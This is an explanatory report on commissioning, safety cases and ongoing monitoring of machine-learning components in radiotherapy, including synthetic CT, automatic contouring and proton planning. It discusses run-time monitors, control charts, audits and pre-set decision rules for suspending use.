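Early detection makes the fallback easier. In Zurich, the software computes the synthetic CT while the patient is still in the scanner, so staff can repeat the scan if they see an artefact. At Karolinska, the software runs its own checks, technologists inspect the image at the scanner, and then a physicist compares any artefacts with the limits. If the image fails, staff try to arrange a CT within the hour.

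Five of the 48 patients in Karolinska's validation stage needed that CT. Staff had forgotten the couch markers for one, and the images of the other four had artefacts or invented structures larger than 3 cm. The failure rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 23%. A hospital that scans ten such patients a week would need one extra CT appointment a week on average, but two or more in over a quarter of weeks.

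The component may also become unavailable to all users at once. The American College of Radiology recommends training staff to return to working without the AI product, deciding who has the authority to switch it off, and considering specific rules for when to do so.

### Releasing in stages

Karolinska removed the real CT only after the commissioning and validation stages, and representatives of the professions involved carried out a risk analysis before each stage. A hospital can also phase the release by user or by patient group, starting with the group for which it has the most evidence. In an abstract for ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society's congress, Gerd Heilemann of the Medical University of Vienna also recommends a silent trial followed by a phased introduction.

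Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, such as a set number of patients with no unexplained deviation above 2%. Otherwise the hospital is likely to move on when it runs short of CT appointments. Results can change between stages for reasons unrelated to the software. In Karolinska's first stage, 93.6% of points in the brain agreed within 1% in dose and 1 mm in distance, compared with 96.6% in the second. Emin and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a stricter procedure for aligning the images.

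A successful trial does not guarantee the same performance in routine use. *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* therefore evaluated its breast cancer network again after release.

### Automatic contouring, where the reference already exists

Commissioning is easier when the old method has already produced reference answers. Doctors have long drawn organ outlines by hand, so a hospital can test contouring software on past patients without new scans. The outlines are still only a partial reference. In most studies they come from one or two oncologists, according to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*.

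*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression test of organ-outlining software at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital had commissioned the software in 2022 and installed a new version in 2025. The team, which included an employee of the software's maker, ran the new version on 95 past patients, 75 of whom already had results from the old version. They tested 45 of the 70 organs the software can outline. The hospital does not use the other 25 and had no validated outlines for them.

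| Site | Patients | Mean Dice coefficient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 18 | 0.81 | Keep in use |
| Thorax | 18 | 0.84 | Keep in use |
| Male pelvis | 18 | 0.89 | Keep in use |
| Abdomen | 20 | 0.95 | Approve for first use |
| Breast | 21 | 0.66 | Refuse, as in 2022 |

The breast results were probably poor because the maker's training outlines followed different guidelines from the hospital's. In one patient, the software also outlined a shoulder as the right breast.

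Another serious failure was not apparent from the averages. In one of the 18 thorax patients, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. A planner who relied on that outline would have applied the spinal canal's dose limit to the wrong place. If 17 outlines score 0.86 and one scores 0, the average is 0.81, which looks like a slight decline. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) notes that gross errors of this kind are a known problem with contouring software. One failure in 18 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 27%, so Barati and colleagues are right to stress that staff must review each case.

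The spinal cord scores also fell for a harmless reason. The hospital's outlines labelled "SpinalCord" show the spinal canal, which is wider than the cord. When the researchers compared the software's cord outlines with these, the new version looked worse than the old one.

If the spinal canal has been outlined on the chest wall, a reviewer can see the error by laying the outline over the CT. Laying a synthetic CT over the MRI doesn't show whether its densities are correct, so synthetic CT needs the dose checks and the period with two scans.

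### Writing the safety argument

The results of commissioning are easier to judge if they are organised into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS, a method they developed at the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Each of its six stages has a template in which developers fill in the claims, assumptions and evidence.

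| Stage | Evidence | Does it need correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role; the safety requirements it must meet | No |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, confirmed by expert review or simulation | No, but testing against them usually does |
| 3. Data | Proof that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced; separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Yes, for the labels |
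| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions; results of internal tests | Yes, for the tests |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers did not use; mathematical proofs where feasible | Yes, for the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Checks of the hardware and of the assumptions made about it; integration tests; a monitoring plan | Yes, where staff repeat the stage 5 tests |

The mathematical proofs in stage 5 typically show only that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, so they cannot replace the missing reference answers.

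Stage 6 can require new tests even when nobody has retrained the network. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a network that finds stop signs has to run on a small computer in a car, so its developers store its parameters less precisely. Because this may make the network less accurate, they repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

A hospital that buys synthetic CT software has to get the evidence for stages 3 and 4 from the maker. It can write the scope and requirements itself, repeat the verification on its own patients and carry out stage 6. Where a stage needs correct answers the hospital lacks, it should state in the argument what it used instead and what that substitute leaves uncertain.

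With Zurich's results, for example, a hospital could claim that the mean dose to pelvic targets is within 2%, based on 20 patients with a real CT. That sample is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The hospital could also claim that the routine check finds dose errors of 4%, but it would have to record that the check may miss smaller errors and a wrong body outline. A reader could then see that the argument depends heavily on the exclusion list and on staff applying it correctly.

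The argument has to change when experience contradicts it. Paterson and colleagues mention software for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in clinical use, could recognise a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this error, so the team had to revise the analysis. Developers have applied the method to systems that treat sepsis, detect wildfires and brake for pedestrians, which shows that the method is workable but not that it prevents accidents. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the choice of data.

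The hospital should keep the argument with the practical records. The American College of Radiology's list of these records includes the software version, the intended use, the acceptance tests and their results, the rules for which scans go to the software, and staff training. The group that approves the product should also record any risks it has accepted and the conditions for withdrawing the product. The maker should not take part in the approval decision.

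### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Staff judge the outputs without limits set beforehand | Nobody can say what result would have led to refusal |
| The test includes only straightforward patients | Failures appear after release, often in patients who have had surgery |
| The two images differ in voxel size, position or labels | Large deviations disappear once the comparison is corrected |
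| The hospital looks only at averages | The mean is good, but one outline is in the wrong part of the body |
| The tolerance is simply the largest deviation seen so far | The check almost never raises an alarm, and planted errors pass |
| The accurate check runs only after the crude one fails | The accurate check finds errors in its monthly runs that the crude one passed |
| Nobody has rehearsed the fallback | The first failed case delays a treatment |
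| Staff install an update without new tests | Results change on the date of the update |

Lee and colleagues call for structured re-verification after changes to the system, and the scans from the side-by-side period make this much easier. A hospital that has kept its paired MRIs and CTs can run a new software version on the stored MRIs and compare the resulting doses with those from the stored CTs, without scanning anyone again. A new scanner or MRI sequence changes the input, so the hospital then needs both scans from new patients.

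## Monitoring the component in use

Commissioning shows how a component performs over a few months, with the scanner, software and patients of that time. After that, the hospital has to stop bad outputs before they harm patients and notice if the component gets worse. A check can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. If a software update makes every dose calculated on a synthetic CT 0.7% too high, no single result looks wrong, but a record of fifty patients shows the change. That record is less useful when a metal plate causes the network to make an error in one patient, because the average over fifty patients hardly changes.

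### Stopping a bad output

A run-time monitor examines each case as the pipeline processes it and can reject, limit or replace the output. The simplest monitors check the input against the intended operating conditions. For a synthetic CT, software can confirm that the MRI came from an approved scanner and sequence, that no slices are missing and that the patient is not on the exclusion list. Engineers can verify these rules by conventional means, but the rules cover only conditions someone thought to write down.

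An input can meet every stated operating condition and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the network's operating conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it would probably not flag a sign that is well represented in the training data but that the network never learned.

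A monitor can check the network's internal values or its output to catch errors on familiar inputs. It can use the component's own confidence, although this may stay high when accuracy falls.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within the approved range. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections in training.

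On 2,212 synthetic images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. This count is strict because the detected and true outlines had to overlap by at least 70% of their combined area. The table converts the published results into rates.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
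| Image appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because they catch almost as many errors together as the total they catch separately. But together they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. This comparison is not entirely fair to the position monitor, which should reject images from outside the approved range even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues also say that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

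They then degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the appearance monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable. The monitor of internal values rejected only 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the correct ones. With medium frosted blur, the appearance monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 16% of the wrong results and 22% of the correct ones. A hospital therefore can't assume a monitor that works for one kind of fault will work for another.

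### Judging a monitor at its threshold

A monitor in use has one threshold, so the hospital needs to know the monitor's detection and false alarm rates at that threshold. Many studies instead report AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks abnormal cases above normal ones across all thresholds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, also reports the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal cases. A perfect detector scores 0%, and one no better than chance scores about 95%.

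For humanoid robots, *RAPT* (2026) fixes the false alarm rate at 0.5% of runs and reports the share of abnormal runs detected. On this measure, its detector scored 34 percentage points higher than the best alternative, and the gap was smaller when measured by AUROC. Some of the older detectors separated normal from abnormal runs reasonably well overall but missed many abnormal ones when false alarms had to be rare.

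The choice of normal cases also affects the result. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared abnormal runs with normal ones at the same point in time and found no added benefit from its proposed signal. An easier pilot test, which compared moments within the same run, would have made the signal's benefit look about ten times as large as in the main test. A hospital that tests a monitor should compare faulty and good scans from similar patients. Otherwise, the monitor may only be distinguishing large patients from small ones.

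### Monitoring the consequence instead of the output

A wrong output is not always dangerous. If a car's network mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, the car still keeps its distance. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) therefore describes a monitor that predicts whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement. In one example, an aircraft taxis along a runway using a neural network that processes camera images, and it must stay within 5 m of the centreline. The monitor uses the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distances from the centreline and conditions such as cloud cover to forecast a range of likely distances over the next few moments.

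A cautious monitor raises the alarm based on the unfavourable end of the forecast range. Suppose it forecasts that the aircraft will be 4 m from the line in three seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The expected position is safe, but there is a 5% chance that the aircraft will be more than 5.15 m from the line, so the monitor intervenes. It can block the network's output, switch to a simpler trusted component or stop the aircraft. The forecast has to extend at least as far ahead as the time needed to react.

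This approach requires measuring the consequence without using the network. Sharifi and colleagues calculate the distance from satellite positions. Until treatment begins, a hospital has no such measurement for a synthetic CT, so it has to rely on the routine dose check.

### Designing the fallback

The fallback should not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If a distorted MRI triggers the alarm, a plan based on standard densities within the same MRI outline repeats the distortion, while a real CT avoids it. The fallback also needs enough capacity for the rejected cases. If monitors on synthetic CTs rejected the same share of cases as the three runway monitors together, a hospital with 40 patients a week would need about 16 extra CT scans each week.

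Limiting an output is sometimes enough. A car can cap the steering angle that a network requests, because a smaller turn is usually a safe substitute for a moment. Replacing an impossible density in a synthetic CT with that of water is riskier, because the material may be bone or metal, so it is better to reject the scan. The software should record every intervention. Otherwise, the monitor could correct a growing number of outputs without anyone noticing that the component is getting worse.

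A monitor that raises no alarm may have failed. This may have happened with the lane-keeping displays that often read "detected" while a separate camera system had low confidence. Staff should therefore test a monitor with planted faults both before and after commissioning.

### Choosing a signal when no correct answers arrive

To notice that a component has become worse, the hospital has to track some metric over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that developers often track drift because correct answers are unavailable in use. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A new MRI sequence, for example, changes the inputs. If surgeons start using an implant that MRI does not show, the scans may look the same as before while the correct densities differ.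 In that case, no statistic computed from the scans would reveal the drift.

| Signal | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| User corrections | Errors that users see and consider worth fixing | Errors they can't see or no longer look for |
| Disagreement with the routine check | A change in the component or in the check | A change that affects both equally |
| Input statistics | New scanner settings or a different mix of patients | Faults in the network, and a changed meaning of the same input |
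| Fixed control cases | Changes in software or settings | Changes in patients or scanners |
| Random audits | Any failure that the reference can reveal | Small increases, unless the audit is large |

Of these checks, re-running fixed control cases takes the least effort. The hospital stores some MRIs and the synthetic CTs the software made from them, and re-runs the software on the same MRIs every month. An unchanged network should reproduce its earlier output almost exactly, so even a 0.1% difference in dose means someone has changed the software, a setting or a conversion table. If the stored cases include real CTs, staff can also tell whether the change is an improvement. The stored MRIs do not test the scanner, but staff can check it by scanning a phantom every month.

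Developers can also use control cases to decide whether to release an update. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes software that drafts clinical notes. Before releasing a changed version, its developers run it on the full set of test cases and compare its scores with those of earlier versions. If developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the same cases, the scores gradually come to overstate the software's performance, so a hospital should withhold some of its own cases from the developers.

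Monitoring several signals is usually better than relying on one. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that checks for technical failures daily and reviews use, failures and data drift weekly, partly with control charts.

### Building a control chart

A control chart shows whether a series of measurements still varies in its usual way. Staff choose a number that every case produces, such as the reading of the water check, which recalculates the dose with the whole body set to water. They record it while other evidence shows that the component works, then calculate the mean and standard deviation. The chart has a centre line at the mean and a control limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. If the readings are normally distributed, about one good case in 370 falls outside the limits.

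Control limits differ from tolerances because they are based on past results rather than on the harm an error could do. If every dose was already 3% too high during the baseline period, the chart will show that error as normal.

Small changes may stay inside the limits, so users of control charts also look for patterns. Two common ones, from a set published by Lloyd Nelson in 1984, are nine consecutive points on the same side of the centre line and six consecutive points in rising or falling order. In random data, a given set of nine points has a 1 in 256 chance of forming the first pattern, and a given set of six has a 1 in 360 chance of forming the second.

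Suppose the water check normally reads 1.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7%, and an update makes the synthetic CT dose 0.7% too high. The average reading falls to 0.8%. With Zurich's limits of −1% and +4%, the check flags only about 0.5% of patients. A control chart with limits at three standard deviations takes 44 patients on average to signal the change.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a reading lies below its usual mean. After each patient, the software calculates

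C_new = max(0, C_old + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm if C exceeds 5. A second sum tracks readings above the mean. This detects the change after about 10 patients on average and gives a false alarm about once in 465 patients.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests a CUSUM chart on software that reads chest X-rays. The chart uses preset limits to signal when the software reports a finding much more or less often than expected. It adjusts only for patients' age and sex, so an outbreak of pneumonia could look like a fault in the software. Logs also need to be kept long enough to be collected. The trial could not report input and output monitoring for one site because the system kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers collected that site's data later.

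### A control chart for automatic contouring

van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, built control charts for organ-outlining software at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. Their signal was user corrections. The system saved each outline twice, once when the network produced it and again after the oncologist had approved the treatment plan. In six months from August 2024 it collected 3,093 pairs of outlines from 545 sets.

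Four measures described how much the users had changed each outline:

- the overlap of the two volumes (the Dice coefficient)
- the overlap of the two surfaces, ignoring differences under 3 mm
- the distance between the surfaces, leaving out the largest 5% of distances
- the length of outline that users had redrawn.

The researchers set the control limits two standard deviations from the mean for normally distributed measures. Most measures were not normally distributed, so for those they used the median as the centre line and the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles as limits. They took these values from routine use because users had worked under different conditions during commissioning. They also adapted the alarm rules.

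| Alarm | Rule | Alarms in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | At least three of the four measures outside their limits | 93 |
| Shift | Nine consecutive points on one side of the centre line, with a 0.5% margin, in at least one measure | 16 |
| Drift | Six consecutive rises or falls in at least one measure | 1 |

Of the 93 outliers, 88 had unusually large corrections and 5 unusually small ones. Staff investigated them all and traced 12 to human error. Some of the cases they reviewed had unusual anatomy, such as fluid in the lungs, and they saved five patients' data for possible retraining.

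The most important alarms concerned the humerus, the upper arm bone. After the hospital upgraded its planning software 15 weeks into the study, this bone had four shifts, compared with none before, and its moving average left the control limits. Users noticed the same decline in their daily work, which supports the alarms but also means the chart was not the only way to find the problem.

The other 12 shifts were temporary, and the moving average stayed within the limits. Many of them may have occurred by chance. If points fell independently on either side of the centre line, 3,093 outlines would produce about six runs of nine for each measure. The margin makes such runs less frequent, but using four measures increases their total number. The average also stayed within the limits for the single drift alarm, which was for redrawn outlines of the brainstem.

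The number of outliers is also a poor measure of the software's quality, because limits set at percentiles of the same data always leave some points outside. Limits based on small samples are unreliable. van Acht and colleagues accept ten cases as a starting point, but even if nothing has changed, a new case has about an 18% chance of falling outside the range of the previous ten on any one measure. They cite a recommendation of 300 cases for charts of individual results. They acknowledge that they did not measure sensitivity or specificity. The software's maker gave the first author a research grant.

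### When users stop correcting

Users corrected outlines less in routine work than during commissioning, although the differences were not statistically significant. Van Acht and colleagues consider automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, but think the nature of the task is a more likely cause. Users probably took extra care during commissioning, and the hospital had told them not to spend much time on changes that hardly affect the dose.

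The chart can't distinguish these explanations from an improvement in the software. Suppose 20% of outlines need correcting and users correct 90% of those, so the chart records corrections in 18% of cases. The software then gets worse and 30% of outlines need correcting, but users have become less careful and correct only half of them. The chart now shows 15%, which looks like an improvement, but the share of outlines with uncorrected errors has risen from 2% to 15%.

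For some organs, the chart could hardly show a fall in corrections. Users accepted 79% of left lung outlines unchanged, so the median overlap was already 1.00, the maximum. To detect careless review, the hospital needs a second signal, such as the share of planted errors that users correct or a sample of outlines that a colleague redraws without seeing the software's version. Van Acht and colleagues also suggest tracking corrections for each user.

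### Proton plans in routine use

van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, describe another approach. At the University Medical Center Groningen, a network predicts the dose distribution for patients with throat cancer, and conventional software then builds a deliverable proton plan that reproduces it as closely as possible. The hospital treated 78 patients this way between March 2023 and June 2025. Four patients with difficult anatomy, such as dental fillings, got manual plans instead.

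The hospital used four checks.

| Check | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A planner spends about two hours trying to improve the plan | 78 | Plans meeting the coverage goal rose from 71 to 73 for the tumour and from 61 to 69 for nearby lymph nodes |
| A separate statistical model predicts the organ doses | 78 | Correlation with the planned doses of 0.96 to 1.00 |
| An oncologist, a planner and a physicist review every slice | 78 | All plans accepted |
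| A planner makes a full manual plan for comparison | 16 (every fifth patient) | All goals met in 16 manual plans and 14 network-based ones |

The comparison plans were blinded. In those 16 patients, the network-based plans gave the salivary glands beside the jaw a lower average dose (15.8 Gy compared with 16.9 Gy) and spared the spinal cord more.

The study used fixed clinical goals and had no control chart, control limits or alarms, so it has no data on what causes alarms. Ten of the 78 final plans fell slightly short of a goal, giving adequate coverage to between 97.5% and 97.9% of a target instead of 98%. The reviewers accepted all ten, which may well have been right for such small shortfalls. But because they rejected no plans, the study can't show how bad a plan would have to be for them to reject it.

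The hospital upgraded its planning software after 14 months, and the main results combine the 51 patients planned before the upgrade with the 27 planned after it. A control chart could have separated the two groups, but with so few patients, the planner's work on each plan and the comparison with manual plans are more useful. A chart could track how many of every 20 unadjusted plans meet the goal for the lymph nodes. At the observed rate of 78%, the average is 15.6 and the lower limit, at three standard deviations, is about 10. The hospital plans fewer than three such patients a month, so each point would take seven months.

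Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest making a manual plan for every tenth patient instead of every fifth as trust grows. That would halve the rate at which the comparison finds failures, so the decision should depend on the comparison results, not on trust. Choosing patients at random would also be better than choosing them at a fixed interval, because staff who can predict which plan will be compared may take extra care with it.

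### How quickly an audit finds a problem

In an audit, the hospital obtains a reference for a random sample of cases. Suppose it treats 40 patients a week with synthetic CTs and takes a real CT of one in ten. If the component's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, it will fail on an average of two patients a week, but the four audited patients will include only 0.2 of those failures. The audit will therefore take about five weeks on average to find its first failure, and by then the component will have processed about 200 patients and failed on about 10 of them.

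| At a failure rate of 5% | One in ten audited | Half audited |
|---|---|---|
| Audited cases per week | 4 | 20 |
| First audited failure, on average | 5 weeks, 200 patients, 10 failures | 1 week, 40 patients, 2 failures |
| 95% chance of at least one audited failure | 15 weeks, 590 patients, 30 failures | 3 weeks, 120 patients, 6 failures |
| Second audited failure, on average | 10 weeks, 400 patients, 20 failures | 2 weeks, 80 patients, 4 failures |

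If the audit covers a fraction *a* of all cases, an average of 1/*a* failures will have occurred by the time it finds one, whatever the failure rate. An audit of one case in ten therefore finds its first failure when about ten have occurred. If each audited case is checked before treatment, the audit protects the patient whose failure it finds, but not the patients affected by the roughly nine earlier failures.

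One audited failure does not prove that the component has become worse, because even at the old rate of 1% the smaller audit would find a failure about every 25 weeks. The hospital should investigate each failure at once, but it needs a further rule for concluding that the rate has risen. If the rule is two or more failures among the last 40 audited cases, a given set of 40 has a 6% chance of triggering it at the old failure rate and a 60% chance at the new one.

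It is better to audit heavily after each change and less in between, because permanently auditing half of all patients would remove much of the benefit of synthetic CT. If the hospital audits half its patients for four weeks after an update and finds no failures in 80 cases, a failure rate of 5% is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only 1.7%. The hospital can then return to auditing one patient in ten.

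### Decision rules set in advance

Staff may be tempted to explain away a change in a signal, particularly if stopping would delay treatments. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) proposes a framework in which makers of medical AI set their decision rules in advance. The framework issues one of four decisions on whether a new version may replace the current one, and an independent alarm indicates whether the current version is still safe to use.

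One of their examples is a model that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They test each new version on a fixed control set of 4,067 patients. The table shows the main rules, which the software applies from top to bottom.

| Finding | Decision on the new version |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 65% | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the reference of 72.3% | Clinical review |
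| 30% to 70% of input features have shifted | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

The alarm goes off if the current version does too badly on new patients or if more than 90% of the input features have shifted. An alarm together with a rejection is the most serious result, because the current version may be unsafe and no replacement is ready. The hospital then needs its fallback for every patient.

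Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds and created faults to trigger each decision. In one round, the new version's sensitivity was 70.2%, and the rules sent it to clinical review. In the next, sensitivity was 69.7%, but the rules approved the version. Extreme inputs in that round had set off the alarm for the current version, which apparently makes the framework suspend the comparison with the reference. Replacing a version that is at risk may be sensible, but approving the worse of two candidates without review is hard to defend. Anyone who writes such rules should test them on invented combinations of results before using them.

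To test detection on a real change, the researchers compared batches of patients from two hospitals. They used a statistical test to check whether each of 34 input features was distributed differently than at the first hospital.

| Patients per batch | Batches from the second hospital flagged |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 500 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital caused a false alarm. At 40 patients a week, collecting 500 takes more than 12 weeks. But the drift scores separated the two hospitals perfectly at 100 patients, so the delay comes from the 30% threshold. A lower threshold would probably detect the change sooner, but someone would have to check it on other data. The 90% threshold never triggered, even on batches made up entirely of patients from the other hospital.

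The framework's second example, a network that outlines brain tumours, shows a weakness of fixed control cases. Across the later versions, the average overlap score rose to 0.93 on incoming patients but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on the control set. The rules rejected these versions. Rejecting them protects patients like those in the control set, but a hospital whose patients have changed might be better off with the newer version. Such a hospital should add recent cases as a separate set and report both scores, because replacing the old set would remove the comparison with earlier versions.

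Afdideh and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a risk analysis. The drift score detects only changes in the inputs.

### When to commission again and who may stop use

Some changes should lead to new tests, chosen to fit the change, even if the monitored signals have not changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of medical AI, recommends local validation whenever the patients, equipment, image processing or workflow differ materially from those the developers used.

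| Change | What the hospital should repeat |
|---|---|
| Update of the component | Stored MRIs with matching CTs, the end-to-end test, then a period of heavier auditing |
| New scanner, coil or MRI sequence | Both scans for a new series of patients |
| New patient group or body site | The exclusion list and both scans for patients in that group |
| New planning software or density table | The end-to-end test, and the baseline of the routine check |
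| Alarm without a known cause | An investigation, with a reference for recent cases |

After a change, the control chart may need new limits. Staff should reset them only when they know the cause and have confirmed that the component still meets its tolerance. Otherwise, any drop in performance becomes part of the baseline.

The same review recommends that hospitals be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version, but it does not specify who should decide. A workable arrangement lets any member of staff send a single patient to the fallback without asking permission. A named physicist or their deputy can stop use for all patients, and must do so when a rule set in advance requires it. The group that approved the component decides whether to restart it, after seeing the cause and the new test results. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop uses up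 some CT appointments, while stopping too late may harm patients. The hospital can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that still works with the current planning software.

As regulators give more weight to oversight in use, these tasks are becoming legal duties. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, quoted by van Acht and colleagues, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor their operation and keep the logs. Van Acht and colleagues note that hospitals need considerable time to build and maintain such monitoring, and raise the argument that suppliers should provide it. Suppliers could provide the logging and the charts, but the hospital should still choose the audit sample and obtain the reference itself, so that a fault in the supplier's software cannot affect both the component and the audit.
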